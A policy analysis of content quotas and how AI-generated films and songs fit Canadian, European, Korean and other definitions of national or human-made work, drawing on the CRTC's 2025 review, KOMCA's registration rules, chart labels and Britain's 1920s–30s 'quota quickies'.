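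### The European and Korean definitions

The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive does not use a points system. A European work must come from a member state or from another European country that has joined the Council of Europe's Convention on Transfrontier Television, which is why British programmes still count after Brexit. It must be made mainly by authors and workers who live in those countries. It must also meet one of three conditions: producers established in those countries made it, such producers supervised and actually controlled its production, or co-producers from those countries paid most of the cost and no outside producer controls the co-production. Separate provisions admit certain co-productions made under agreements with countries outside Europe.

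These conditions concern residence, control and money, not language, setting or subject. An English-language thriller set in Chicago can therefore be a European work if a Hungarian company makes it with a mostly European crew. The directive does not define "mainly", whereas the Canadian test uses an exact percentage.

The EU's loose definition of a European work could let AI-generated works count toward quotas. Suppose three people in Lisbon, working for a Portuguese company, generate an animated series with an American model. All the authors and workers live in the EU, and the producer is established there. The model is neither an author nor a worker, so its origin doesn't matter. Unless a national regulator or a court reads "made with authors and workers" as requiring a certain amount of human work, the series counts as much as one that employed 200 animators. The Society of Audiovisual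 Authors wants to exclude AI-generated works from the definition.

Korea's definition is the simplest. A film is Korean if the person or company that produced it has its principal place of business in Korea. A co-production with foreign partners can also count if it is officially recognized as a Korean film. For a purely domestic production, the nationality of the director, writers and cast makes no difference. A Korean company could generate an entire feature with AI, and a cinema could count each day it showed the film toward the 73 days the law requires.

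### Why the tests avoid judging content

All four definitions rely on facts that an official can check without judging the work. In Canada, producers who apply for the federal film tax credit list a personnel number for each key person. The Canadian Audio-Visual Certification Office (CAVCO) issues those numbers only to citizens and permanent residents. The approach is the same for sensitive facts such as Indigenous identity. At the CRTC's 2025 radio hearing, the Indigenous Music Office said it was developing an Indigenous version of MAPL, with identity verification as its foundation.

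Scoring a work by its makers' nationalities lets a producer calculate the score before hiring anyone and take the result to a bank. It also spares officials from deciding whether a script is Canadian enough, which would put them uncomfortably close to censorship. But the makers' nationalities are only a proxy for Canadian content. A thriller set in Ohio counts if its director, writer and cast are Canadian, while a film about the Canadian prairies with a foreign director, writer and cast does not.

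The CRTC reopened this question in its 2025 review, starting from the view that cultural elements should stay out of the test. Many participants agreed because they considered such elements subjective. The Indigenous Screen Office argued that including them would restrict Indigenous storytelling, and Quebec's producers' association quoted a line from an earlier workshop report, "there are many ways of being Canadian". The stage and film technicians' union IATSE countered that other countries use easily verified cultural criteria, such as whether the story is set in the country or its characters come from there. The CRTC also had public opinion research in which Canadians treated locations, actors and stories as important markers of a Canadian programme.

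It settled on one optional bonus point. All the lead characters in a drama, up to five, must be identifiably Canadian or Indigenous, and the synopsis must identify them as such. The story must take place entirely in an identified part of Canada. Every episode of a series must meet all the criteria, so a family drama that sends its characters to Paris for one episode would lose the point for the whole series. This is a crude measure of whether a story is Canadian, but it requires so little judgement that two officials would nearly always apply it the same way. The point adds to the score without raising the total needed, so creators who set their stories elsewhere are not penalised.

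In 2015 the CRTC tried to make room for cultural value by creating a special route for dramas adapted from best-selling Canadian novels and for dramas with large budgets. The route received three applications in ten years, and none succeeded. The new test replaces it with a bonus point for any programme adapted from a Canadian written work.

A human-made quota could not rely on credits in the way national quotas do, because a credit shows that a person had the job of director but not how much of the directing that person did.

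### The CRTC's ruling on AI

The 2025 review also raised the question of whether AI can fill a key creative position. The CRTC had invited comments on whether AI-generated content should count as Canadian. The unions Unifor and CPSC-SCFP, the Directors Guild of Canada and Music Canada, among others, wanted to put human creators first and keep AI as a support tool. Broadcasters wanted freedom to automate tasks and cut costs. Rogers supported AI only where it improves efficiency, and Channel Zero urged the CRTC not to make firm rules yet.

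Some participants went further and opposed any test based on AI use. The Independent Broadcast Group, which represents smaller broadcasters, argued that AI-generated material should not affect a production that otherwise qualifies, as long as the people using the AI tool are Canadian. The weather broadcaster Pelmorex wanted AI-generated and AI-assisted content, including its AI-assisted avatar, to count as Canadian when its Canadian staff produce it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, considered determining the nationality of AI outputs impractical and noted that their copyright and authorship were unsettled.

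The Independent Broadcast Group has a reasonable argument from precedent, since the CRTC has always looked at the nationality of the people who use cameras and editing programs, not of the tools. McCarthy Tétrault's *CRTC Signals Human-First Approach to AI in Canadian Content Certification* (2026), a law firm's commentary, similarly asks whether the CRTC has departed from its usual neutrality between technologies, since the move from hand-drawn to digital animation also affected jobs and received no special treatment. But digital animation still needed animators, whose citizenship the CRTC could check. An AI system can leave a position with nobody in it, and a test that awards points for filling positions has to account for that.

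In a short decision, the CRTC found that the record had not produced clear policy proposals on AI or a clear path forward. It then stated its own view that humans should fill the key creative positions, perform the key creative functions and hold creative control, while AI may serve as a tool to assist in making Canadian content. The CRTC will apply this approach when it evaluates productions. It gave economic opportunity and pay for Canadian creators as its reason, which puts the ruling closer to the income aim than to the cultural one.

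The CRTC is inconsistent about whether humans must fill key positions. In its summary it wrote that these positions "need to be staffed by humans and not by AI", but it used "should" in the ruling itself, in Appendix 2, and in a backgrounder for the public (CRTC, 2025). The February draft would write the criteria of both appendices into law, so a court would have to interpret "should". McCarthy Tétrault reads it as a firm rule under which a position filled by AI earns no points, though the production can still qualify on its other positions. The CRTC will probably apply it that way.

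Under the draft regulations, a programme also counts as Canadian if it holds a certificate for the federal tax credit, whether or not the CRTC has examined it. So the CRTC's statement on AI would apply to those productions only if the tax-credit office adopted a similar rule.

Elsewhere in the policy, the CRTC added effects directors to the positions that earn a point, partly because it expects the supervision of visual effects to matter more as AI tools spread. A visual effects director manages a team and reviews its work, so someone who oversees AI-generated shots might plausibly earn the point. A composer, by contrast, earns a point only by composing original music for the production.

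### What happens to the score when AI takes a job

The CRTC's test divides points earned by points possible, so using AI can affect the result by changing either number. A production with six Canadian points out of a possible ten passes at exactly 60%. If the producer replaces a foreign composer with AI-generated music, the six Canadian points don't change. If the composer's position then counts as unused, its point leaves the total and the production scores six out of nine, or 67%. If the position stays in the total, the production still scores 60%.

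That production passes under both readings. The readings give different results for the CRTC's own failing example, the drama with five points out of nine. The table shows the results for that drama and two other cases.

| Production | Before AI | AI position leaves the total | AI position stays in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of ten points Canadian; AI replaces a foreign composer | 60%, passes | 6/9 = 67%, passes | 6/10 = 60%, passes |
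| The CRTC's failing example; AI replaces the foreign composer | 5/9 = 56%, fails | 5/8 = 62.5%, passes | 5/9 = 56%, fails |
| Six of ten points Canadian; AI replaces a Canadian composer | 60%, passes | 5/9 = 56%, fails | 5/10 = 50%, fails |
| All ten points Canadian; AI replaces the composer, editor, designer and director of photography | 100%, passes | 6/6 = 100%, passes | 6/10 = 60%, passes |

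In the second row, a programme that did not qualify as Canadian now qualifies because software is used in place of a foreign worker. A quota meant to support human creators should not reward that substitution.

Neither appendix settles which reading is right. Appendix 1 excludes the points for any position that a production "does not use", and gives no guidance on positions that AI fills. The interpretation notes in Appendix 2 describe most positions in terms of "the person filling" them, which suggests that a position doesn't exist without a person. But the CRTC also wrote that humans should perform the key creative functions, which makes more sense if a function that AI performs is still in use and fails the test. This second reading fits the purpose of the ruling better, and the CRTC could adopt it by adding one sentence to Appendix 1.

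The same ambiguity affects the mandatory positions, where the consequences could be larger. Under a footnote, these positions must go to Canadians "when used in a production". If casting a synthetic performer means that the lead role is not "used", the requirement for a Canadian lead lapses too. The CRTC would very likely refuse to certify a drama that relied on this reading, but it would have to cite its general statement about human control rather than the scoring rules.

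Music leaves another loophole, even if AI positions stay in the total. A production can earn a bonus point if more than half of the existing music it uses is Canadian, but not if it has a foreign composer. An AI system is not a hired composer, so the producer in the second row could generate the score, license one Canadian song and gain a point, for six out of nine, or 67%. Canada's screen composers had already objected that a point for buying rights would reward a purchase instead of a job, although they were thinking of recorded songs, not AI.

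The last row shows that a production can pass even the strict reading with AI in several key roles. With a Canadian director, screenwriter and two leads, it has six of its ten points, even if AI composed the music, edited the pictures, designed the sets and did the camerawork. The 60% threshold lets producers hire foreigners for the remaining roles, but it also lets them use AI instead of hiring anyone. Under the definition the record industry has proposed for songs, in which one key AI element is enough, such a film could well count as AI-generated.

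The conditions on money and copyright restrict AI more than the CRTC may have intended. At least 75% of post-production spending must go to services that Canadians provide in Canada, so a producer who pays a foreign AI company $10,000 for post-production must spend at least $30,000 on Canadian services. But the condition applies only to the Canadian share of spending, so a producer who cuts the post-production budget from $400,000 to $40,000 still passes if $30,000 of it goes to Canadians. Copyright could be a harder obstacle for a fully generated programme, because Canadians could not own the required 20% if a court ruled that the programme had no copyright.

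As AI spreads, the system's most important weakness will be its reliance on credits. A Canadian screenwriter who types a premise into a model and spends an afternoon correcting the result can still sign a contract, appear in the credits and bring the production two points. When several people share the job, the CRTC requires at least 80% of them to be Canadian, but it counts only people, so a model that wrote most of the dialogue does not affect the percentage. The CRTC can ask for contracts and attestation forms, which would establish who held the position. Its ruling also requires that the person had creative control, but the CRTC has not explained how much of the writing a screenwriter can hand to a model before losing that control.

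## Defining human-made work

A credit shows that a person held a job, so a quota for human-made work also needs a rule about how much of the job that person must have done. No country seems to have written one for a quota yet. But collecting societies, chart compilers, record companies and the organisers of the Oscars have had to write similar rules to decide which works to pay, rank or reward. A legislator would probably start from their definitions, which differ on some ordinary cases.

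### No AI at all

The Korea Music Copyright Association (KOMCA) adopted the strictest definition. From 24 March 2025, a songwriter registering a new song had to tick boxes guaranteeing that the work "did not utilize AI and was created solely through human creative contributions". KOMCA confirmed that this meant a "0%" contribution from AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *South Korea's largest music copyright collective just banned registration of songs*. Songwriters accepted civil and criminal responsibility for false declarations, and KOMCA could withhold their royalties or delete the song.

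Under a rule like this, officials do not have to judge how much AI was used in a work. Even using a chord-suggestion tool built into a songwriter's software disqualified a song. The rule was stricter than the position of the Korean government, which has said since 2023 that people may hold copyright in the human-made parts of a work made partly with AI. KOMCA described the rule as "a management measure" for a period without clear legal standards.

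The rule was also narrower than it looks, because KOMCA handles melodies and lyrics, not recordings. A record company could still use AI to translate a singer's vocals into other languages, as the K-pop company HYBE has done. A quota applies to the finished recording or film, where a ban on all AI would affect almost everything. *Most mainstream films already use AI* (Binns and Thomas, 2026) reports that AI-assisted software breaks down the script for most studio features, and that AI-assisted dubbing and subtitling are now standard.

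The larger problem was that the rule relied on songwriters to disclose AI use that would cost them royalties. The Korean newspaper Edaily's *AI 음악 저작권 등록 기준 공백 장기화* (2026) reports that a speaker at a meeting in the National Assembly's office building in October 2026 complained that songwriters who admitted using AI received no royalties, while those who hid it collected theirs. KOMCA had conceded in March that no technology could establish with certainty whether a songwriter had used AI, and in the same month state auditors reported signs of AI in thousands of registered songs. A no-AI rule in a quota would likewise exclude the work of producers who admitted using AI and count the work of those who hid it.

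### Human authorship, as in copyright

Copyright law offers a softer definition. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that a work keeps its protection when people use AI "to assist rather than stand in for human creativity", as long as it contains a "sufficient" amount of human expression. Typing prompts alone does not make someone an author. Applicants must disclose purely AI-generated material and leave it out of the claim. The Korea Copyright Commission takes a similar view of output that shows no human creative contribution, according to the Korean chapter of the legal guide *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026).

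Several collecting societies have made this principle a rule for registering songs. Pyo (2026) reports in *AI music is already charting. Korea is slow to respond* that BMI and ASCAP in the United States and SOCAN in Canada accept songs with an identifiable human contribution, such as the lyrics or the melody, and refuse songs generated solely from prompts. Germany's GEMA and the Dutch society BumaStemra do much the same. According to Edaily's *美·英·獨은 인간 창작분 인정* (2026), societies in the main foreign markets rely on creators' declarations, and they delete the registration and recover the money if a declaration turns out to be false. The Grammy Awards have had a comparable rule since 2023, which bars works with no human authorship from every category.

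Copyright is difficult to use as the test for a quota because it attaches to parts of a work. If a person writes the words and software generates the tune, the writer owns the words and probably no one owns the tune. A collecting society can pay for the words alone, but a radio regulator has to decide whether the song's airtime counts toward the quota.

For a song made partly by software, the regulator could count half of the airtime or require that people hold at least half of the songwriting credit, as Canada's rule for collaborations requires of Canadians. But credit shares are reliable only because a false share costs another writer royalties, and software collects none. If a lyricist claims credit for the whole song, including a melody generated by a model, no co-writer loses money, so no one complains.

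The threshold is also very low. These societies exclude only songs with no human contribution, so a person who rewrites one verse of an AI-generated song may be able to register at least part of it. A quota with that threshold would exclude little except unedited AI-generated work.

### KOMCA's 22 days

KOMCA tried to move from its no-AI rule to something like the copyright approach, and the attempt lasted just over three weeks. Its board approved new rules on 28 July 2026, and they took effect on 3 August. Music Business Worldwide's *South Korea's KOMCA ends ban on AI-assisted songs* (2026) sets out what a songwriter had to do:

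- say which parts of the song involved AI, and name the tools
- describe his or her own creative contribution
- confirm that the song did not come from a prompt alone
- confirm that a person made a "substantial and leading" contribution to its melody, lyrics, structure or arrangement.

KOMCA required no particular paperwork, but it advised members to keep project files, revision histories, sheet music and prompt logs. It could ask for this evidence, send a song for technical review or refer it to an internal panel, and the songwriter then had 30 days to respond. It could punish a false filing by withholding royalties, reclaiming past payments and ending the songwriter's contract. It also planned a penalty of up to three times the amount wrongly received if the false filing was intentional or grossly negligent.

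The definition's phrase "substantial and leading" sounds demanding, and "leading" rules out a modest contribution. But the list of elements ends in "or", so a person who led only on the lyrics could qualify. The copyright columnist Kim Ji-wook (2026), in *WIPO조차 답 못 낸 'AI 음악 저작권'*, describes the rules as admitting only the parts of a song in which KOMCA recognised this kind of human participation. On that reading, KOMCA would have paid the lyricist for the lyrics and no one for the tune.

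Critics objected that society had not reached a consensus on AI music. On 18 August the culture ministry sent KOMCA an official letter calling for wider public discussion. The board withdrew the rules on 25 August and cancelled the registrations it had accepted in the meantime. Because the objections concerned the lack of agreement and consultation rather than the wording, the episode is little evidence of whether the definition would have worked. It does show that a private body is vulnerable to opposition when it settles such a question alone, and a regulator who changed a quota's definition by notice could expect similar opposition.

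Since then KOMCA has resumed holding up songs whose writers declare AI use. Its chairman, Lee Si-ha, said on 30 November that Melon still held the copyright royalties for MEOMURU's number-one song, according to Edaily's *머무르 돌풍 속 음저협 공청회* (2026). The maker of an earlier chart entry, "Forest of the Heart", earns money only from the separate rights held by a track's producer.

KOMCA has since surveyed 572 of its members and presented the results at the November hearing. Of those surveyed, 81.5% wanted standards soon (Park, 2026, *KOMCA seeks rules for AI music*). On what should qualify, 59.3% favoured songs that people wrote and composed with AI as an auxiliary tool, and 46.9% supported registering only the human-made portions of mixed works. A further option, admitting no AI-assisted music, drew 28.5%, while 23.3% would admit even fully generated songs. The answers total well over 100%, so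 members could evidently choose more than one. The most popular option is a middle position, but more than a fifth of respondents chose each extreme, so legislators should expect opposition from both sides.

### Humans in named roles

A law can also require that humans do particular jobs. The CRTC's ruling, for example, says that humans should fill a Canadian programme's key creative positions. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences has adopted a similar rule for the 2027 Oscars. According to Binns and Thomas, films with AI-generated actors are ineligible, and so are scripts that are not demonstrably human-authored. The Academy does not ban AI tools, but its voters judge whether people substantively drove a film's creative direction.

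The word "demonstrably" gives these rules one clear advantage over the chart rules discussed below, because it puts the burden of proof on the film-maker, who is the only person likely to have the drafts. The choice of roles is harder to defend as a general definition of human-made work. The rules cover acting and writing, the contributions audiences notice, but leave background images, visual effects and most of the editing to the voters' discretion.

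Even acting can be hard to classify as human-made. Robert Zemeckis used AI to make Tom Hanks and Robin Wright look younger, live on set, in *Here* (2024). *As Deep as the Grave* used AI to recreate Val Kilmer, who died in 2025. Hanks and Wright performed their roles and Kilmer did not, but film-makers will produce plenty of cases in between, such as a stand-in's body combined with a generated face and voice.

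A regulator could copy the rule about scripts and actors, but not the part that relies on voters, who do not have to give reasons or treat two similar films alike.

### Lead vocals and key instruments

On 10 July 2026, the record industry announced labels that sort recordings by their main components. A recording counts as AI-generated if it has an AI lead vocal or a key AI instrumental performance, or if it was generated entirely from a prompt. The AI-assisted label applies only if humans "performed the lead vocal and primary instruments". Eight organisations back the labels, including the American record industry body RIAA, the international federation IFPI, the Grammys and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. IMPALA's *Music community introduces new labelling programme to distinguish generative AI* (2026) gives the full wording.

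This definition is the easiest to apply because it depends on identifiable events, such as whether a person sang the lead vocal. It is harder to apply to music with no obvious lead. If software generated two of the eight layers in a dance track, someone has to decide whether either of those two is "key".

The industry designed the labels to inform listeners, not to exclude anyone. They apply only to recordings and do not cover generative AI in "lyrics, composition, music videos or cover art at this point". If a model writes a song and a person sings it with a human band, the recording needs no label.

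### "Substantially human made"

The least precise wording is in the chart rules that a group of music companies, including all three majors, proposed on 29 July 2026. Music Business Worldwide lists six criteria for a recording made with generative AI. It must be "substantially human made", a phrase the companies did not define. The AI service must be authorised and lawful. The recording must raise no concerns about stream or chart manipulation, comply with copyright and other laws, follow the AI service's terms of use, and carry a suitable signal to consumers.

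IFPI (2026) adopted the criteria a day later, also without defining the phrase. The criteria apply to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and it is working with its national groups to extend them to more than 20 others.

Five of the six criteria have little to do with who made the recording. Under a law that copied the whole list, a song that a band wrote and played would fail if its producer used an unlicensed tool for the backing vocals. There may be good reasons to discourage unlicensed tools, but a quota that did so would protect licensing income as well as human work, and a court or trade partner might ask which aim it served.

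"Substantially" is ambiguous: it can mean "mostly" or "to a significant degree". A recording in which people contributed a third of the creative elements would fail under the first meaning and pass under the second. The criteria also favour inclusion in cases of doubt, since they exclude a recording only "where there is reason to believe" that it fails. This is workable for a chart, where only a small number of popular songs need to be examined. But a service filling a quota would choose the works itself, and would have a strong incentive to choose ones that no one had reason to look into.

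The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA), which now bars AI-generated recordings from its charts, has gone furthest in defining human-made work. In its guidance, ARIA (2026) explains that "Human creative input is the primary driver of the work" and that it judges each recording on its own facts. It expects this to "get harder before it gets easier".

ARIA also treats some uses of AI as too minor to affect a track's eligibility. These are AI mastering, AI drum machines, using AI to split a recording into its separate instruments, and AI-made instrument sounds that a person then plays. This list is probably the most useful part of the guidance for anyone drafting a quota, because it settles many cases that officials would otherwise have to decide.

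Without such guidance, people can disagree about whether a work is human-made, as they did in Sweden. In January 2026 IFPI Sweden barred "Jag vet, du är inte min", by the AI artist Jacub, from the national chart because it was mainly AI-generated. The team behind the song replied that human songwriters and producers had made it through a "human-driven creative process", as the composer Steve Canfield recounts in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026). Both statements could be true, because people may have directed every step while software produced most of what listeners hear. The phrase "substantially human made" does not specify whether the direction or the output counts.

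### Five works against the definitions

The table applies each definition to five works, on the assumption that people did everything except the tasks named. In the third case, software wrote the words and melody, and people perform them. The YouTube creator Joseon HipHop wrote the lyrics to "Forest of the Heart", released in May 2026, and used the music generator Suno for the melody and vocals. The song reached number 89 on Melon's Top 100.

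| Definition | Human recording mastered with AI | "Forest of the Heart" | Human singer, AI-written song | Film with human script and AI images | Song from one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | Out (but in under KOMCA's version, which ignored recordings) | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Human authorship, as in copyright | In | In, for the lyrics | Song out; performance separate | In, for the script | Out |
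| KOMCA's August 2026 rules | In | Probably in, for the lyrics | Out, unless a person led the arrangement | Not covered | Out |
| Humans in every main role | In | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Academy rules | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Out if it has AI-generated actors; otherwise up to voters | Not covered |
| RIAA and IFPI labels | In | Out | In | Not covered | Out |
| "Substantially human made", on ARIA's reading | In | Out | Unclear | Not covered | Out |

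Every definition that covers music excludes the song made from one prompt, and only a ban on all AI excludes the recording mastered with AI. If most works were like these two, the choice of definition would hardly matter.

The results differ for the two songs in between. Collecting societies would register the lyrics of "Forest of the Heart" and refuse a song written entirely by software, whoever sang it. The record industry's labels give the opposite result for both. Neither result is wrong, because collecting societies exist to pay songwriters and so look at the writing, while the labels come from record companies and performers and cover the performance.

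A quota needs its own definition of human-made music, which should depend on the quota's aim. The labels' approach suits a quota meant to provide income for singers and session musicians. The copyright approach suits one meant to provide income for songwriters, though with a higher threshold than the societies use. Requiring both a human writer and a human performer would exclude both songs, and would come closest to what most people probably mean by a human-made song. It would also exclude more work by people who consider themselves musicians, including lyricists who turned to Suno because they cannot sing.

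The definition is less settled for film, because the music industry's definitions do not cover it. A rule modelled on the one for lead vocals would exclude a film with generated images. Under a role-based test, the answer depends on how many roles the law requires people to fill. A film that people directed, wrote, edited and scored would earn six of the ten points in Canada's long-standing scheme, even if no one had acted in it or photographed anything. Whether it then qualified would depend on how the regulator treated the missing lead actors. The copyright approach would protect the script, and perhaps people's selection and arrangement of the images, but would not determine whether the film counts as human-made.

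### Whether the rules should cover songwriting

Canfield objects that the industry's rules never address who wrote the song. He explains that a recorded performance leaves acoustic traces, which the streaming service Deezer has built software to find, but a chord progression or a second verse leaves none, so the industry standardised the part it could check. He also points out that the industry could have gone further, since Apple Music introduced four tags in March 2026, four months before the industry announced its labels. One of Apple's tags covers composition, which MusicRadar confirms includes AI-generated lyrics.

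The objection is clearly right about the labels, because the announcement explicitly excludes songwriting. It is weaker against the chart rules. ARIA (2026) also publishes the full code for its charts, which excludes titles where AI generated the primary portion of "the creative elements of the Title or Product". Melody and lyrics are creative elements on any ordinary reading, so ARIA could refuse an AI-written song under its existing code. But the guidance's examples of AI-generated recordings all concern performance or wholly prompted music. It also describes the excluded category as recordings "with no human performance at its centre", so a record company would reasonably conclude that a human singer is enough.

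The omission matters because in KOMCA's survey of its members, who are songwriters, composers and publishers, 46.9% had already used AI in creating music. A quota based on the labels would ignore the kind of AI use they report. A radio station could also fill a human-made quota with AI-generated songs performed by session singers.

A legislator could close the gap by using the labels to test the recording and the collecting society's registration to test the song. Producers already deal with both, so this would add little paperwork. The combined test would exclude "Forest of the Heart" because of its vocals, and the AI-written song because no society would register it. The societies' low threshold is again the weak point, because someone could change a few lines of a generated lyric, register the result as partly human, and pass both halves of the test. To prevent this, the law would need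 its own minimum for the human share of the writing, which no one can measure from the finished song.

The objection identifies a gap, but the obvious remedy is more self-reporting by producers. KOMCA's experience between 2025 and 2026 is the best available evidence of how self-reporting works when honest answers cost money.

### Arbitrary lines and checkable ones

One argument is that any definition of human-made work will be arbitrary, and that an arbitrary definition is good enough if officials can check whether a work meets it. National quotas support this. No principle explains why a song should need to meet two of the four criteria in Canada's MAPL test, or why 60% of the points makes a programme Canadian, but the tests have lasted because their results are predictable.

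By this standard, the definitions rank in nearly the reverse of the order their wording suggests. KOMCA admitted that no one could verify "no AI at all", although the phrase sounds exact. "Substantially human made" leads to an argument about every hard case. A human lead vocal is a much better criterion because an official can check that the singer exists and has a contract, and can watch the singer perform the song again, without relying on the producer's honesty alone.

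One reason to be cautious is that an arbitrary line attracts people who do the least needed to cross it. Under ARIA's guidance, a version of a song in which people have replaced the AI-generated parts is a new recording and can enter the charts on its own merits. A producer could generate 100 songs, pick the best five and pay a singer and a few players to record them. All five would probably count. Whether this defeats the quota depends on its aim. The quota would still raise performers' income, because the singer and players would earn fees they would not otherwise have earned, but songwriters would earn nothing and no person would have written a new song.

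Canada's rules have the same weakness, since producers there also hire to fit the points. But a foreign producer who wants Canadian status has to give jobs and money to Canadians, in proportions that the CRTC sets, while adding a human voice to a generated song might take an afternoon.

AI is also making the checkable facts less clear. ARIA treats a recording as AI-assisted if a tool "materially changed a human performance", and it mentions tools that turn one voice into another or a voice into an instrument. Suppose someone hums a tune into a phone, and software converts the humming into a trained soprano and a string section. A human performance underlies each part. ARIA would probably still refuse the track, because it allows AI only a minor role in an assisted recording, but that would be a judgement of degree. The lead-vocal rule was appealing because it avoided such judgements.

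The reply therefore holds for a definition based on an event that leaves independent evidence, such as a person singing in a studio, as long as that event remains distinct from its imitations. It does not hold for wording that depends on degree. A legislator who accepts this would put the general aim in the statute and the list of components in regulations, which are easier to revise as tools change. A duty to consult before each revision would have prevented most of KOMCA's trouble in August.

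### South Africa's missing rule

A country can also have a content quota without defining human-made work. South African radio stations must play a minimum share of local music. But the collecting society Samro sets no minimum for human input, and the public broadcaster, the SABC, has no firm rules on AI-assisted songs, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *AI music is here and the South African rulebook is blank*.

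The country's official chart does have a rule, because IFPI runs it and applied the principles there in July. The chart, Samro and the SABC could therefore each treat the same song differently. Suppose a lyricist in Durban writes a verse and a chorus and has Suno generate the rest, as the maker of "Forest of the Heart" did in Korea. The chart would probably reject the recording as not substantially human made. Samro sets no minimum for human contribution, so it would have little basis for rejecting the song. An SABC station would have to decide for itself whether playing it counted towards the local-music quota.

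If stations count such songs, generated music can take airtime that the quota was meant to secure for South African musicians, without any public decision to allow it. If they refuse, the lyricist has no published standard to appeal to, and another station may decide the opposite. Many KOMCA members found its rule too strict, but they knew what it required.

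## Setting the share and what it is a share of

A quota needs a definition of human-made work so that the regulator knows what to count. It also needs a percentage and a base to which that percentage applies. A service will look for the cheapest way to comply with whichever base the law sets.

| Base | What earns credit | Cheapest way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Airtime | Hours or plays, whatever the audience | Play protected work at night, or repeat a few songs |
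| Screening days | Days on which a cinema shows a qualifying film | Give one or two hits long runs, or show films to empty halls |
| Films a distributor handles | Length or number of films | Commission very cheap films |
| Catalogue titles | Titles on offer, watched or not | License old or cheap titles in bulk |
| Listening or viewing time | What people play | Steer users toward protected work, or tolerate fake plays |

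None of the quotas described so far uses listening or viewing time, although it is the only base that measures whether anyone heard or saw the work. One reason may be that it makes a service answerable for what its users choose. When a ballad made with AI reached number one on Melon in November 2026, a listening quota would have counted its plays against Melon even if Melon had done nothing to promote the song. The other bases measure things a service controls, which is also why services can game them.

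### Quota quickies

The best-documented gaming of a quota happened in Britain. By 1926 British films had fallen to less than 5% of the films shown in the country's cinemas, according to a speech in Hansard's *cinematograph films bill*. In response, the Cinematograph Films Act of 1927 set two quotas, one for cinemas and one for distributors. A distributor's quota depended on how many feet of film it registered each year.

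The large American distributors wanted to release Hollywood films rather than British ones, so several commissioned the cheapest films that would qualify. *Financial and Political Aspects of State Intervention in the British Film Industry* (Street, 1985) describes contracts in which distributors often set no conditions on cost or quality and paid when the negative arrived. The trade called the results "quota quickies". Cinemas took them because distributors would not otherwise supply the Hollywood films they wanted. British producers told the Departmental Committee on Cinematograph Films (1936) that the Act was at fault because it set percentages but did not require any level of quality.

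Street's figures show that in 1934–35 eight of the nine foreign-controlled distributors registered British film to within about 1,000 feet of the minimum they owed. MGM, for example, owed 89,000 feet and registered 89,000. United Artists was the exception, owing 27,000 and registering 52,000. Gaumont-British, a British company that also made films, owed 47,000 and registered 210,000. The quickies were also rarely the main film on a programme. Five American distributors offered 55 British films between them in 1936, and only eight were first features.

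Members of the film technicians' union told the Departmental Committee on Cinematograph Films about a quota film that was shown to the cleaners, and their questioner conceded that this "seems to comply with the Act". The union members agreed that the case was exceptional. A year later, an MP complained in the Commons that cinemas with foreign backers were filling the quota by showing inferior films when few people were there to see them (Hansard, 1937).

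The quickies did some good. The seven major American distributors bought their 44 quota films of 1931 from 36 different British producers, and Street argues that these orders kept many independent companies alive through the arrival of sound. Technicians and actors got steady employment, and some of the cheap comedies were popular in the north of England. Cinemas as a whole had enough British films they wanted, since British films made up 25.5% of what they showed in 1935, when the law required 15%. MGM's representative argued in defence that the big British chains kept the best British films for themselves.

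So the distributors' quota did better on jobs than on exposure or reputation. An AI-generated quickie would fail on all three, because a producer could fill the quota without hiring a crew.

### The cost test of 1938

Nearly everyone in the trade wanted to get rid of the quickies, but they disagreed about how. Producers proposed a minimum total cost of £15,000 a film and the technicians' union £12,000. Cinema owners feared that a cost test would leave them short of films and wanted a panel to watch each one and judge its entertainment value. The departmental committee, chaired by Lord Moyne, also preferred a viewing test, because it thought that producers could evade a cost test and that a cost test would hurt small companies. But it wanted an independent commission to do the viewing, and the trade's hostility to that idea helped to defeat both the commission and the viewing test.

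The technicians had the better argument, because a cost test, like Canada's points for programmes, does not depend on anyone's taste.

The union's journal, The Cine Technician, called for a law with clear-cut categories. One of the union's witnesses had also explained how a cost test would affect distributors. If every quota film cost £12,000, a distributor could not afford to make films that had no hope of being shown.

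Parliament adopted a cost test in 1938. The Act, as printed in the Kinematograph Year Book (1939), let a long film count toward the distributors' quota only if its labour costs were at least £7,500 and at least £1 per foot. The Board of Trade, the ministry in charge, could exempt a film with special entertainment value. According to Time's *Buy British*, more expensive films earned extra credit in the hope that Hollywood would make films in Britain that it could sell worldwide. A film with labour costs of $112,500 counted as two films, and one with $187,500 counted as three. The government also lowered the distributors' starting percentage. The minister argued that quickies had made up much of the old percentage (Hansard, 1938).

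The number of British long films registered fell sharply, from 212 in the year to March 1936 (Street's table) to 92 between 1 April 1938 and 18 March 1939 (Hansard, 1939). Labour costs for the later films averaged about £3 5s per foot, more than three times the minimum. The cost test cannot fully explain these changes. The industry had suffered a financial crash in 1937, and both the lower percentage and the extra credits reduced the number of films that distributors needed.

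A floor on labour costs would help a human-made quota for film and television by excluding most cheaply generated films without anyone having to detect AI. It would also exclude a first feature that five friends made for almost nothing, unless officials granted an exemption, which would make taste a factor again. Producers could also pad the fees. Largely for that reason, the chairman of the 1936 hearing favoured leaving out company directors' fees, overheads and story costs. The test would be useless for music, since a songwriter alone at a piano has hardly any labour costs.

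### Late hours, repeats and old work

Airtime quotas give stations an incentive to schedule protected work when it least harms their ratings. In the early years of Canada's radio quota, some stations bunched Canadian records late at night or early in the morning, in blocks nicknamed "beaver hours". The *Radio Regulations, 1986* deal with this by applying the 35% requirement separately to the whole week and to weekdays between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m.

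The UK's *Cinematograph Films Act 1948* included similar protections in its quota for cinemas. A British film counted only if the cinema showed the whole of it at least once between 5 and 10 p.m. The first feature had to be British on a set percentage of days. The Act normally defined the first feature as the long film with the highest daily rental, so a cinema could not meet this requirement with a cheap supporting film. Cinemas also had to meet the quota separately in the first six months of the year, so they could not leave all their British films until the end.

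Under another of the 1948 rules, films first registered more than four years before the quota period normally did not count. Nearly every song or film released before about 2022 is human-made, and the release date alone is enough to prove it. A service could therefore meet a human-made quota most easily with old work, which requires no new paperwork and which the service probably has already. Filling the quota with albums from the 1970s would keep human work in circulation, but it would do little for people trying to earn a living from new songs. A quota meant to protect their income would need a similar age limit.

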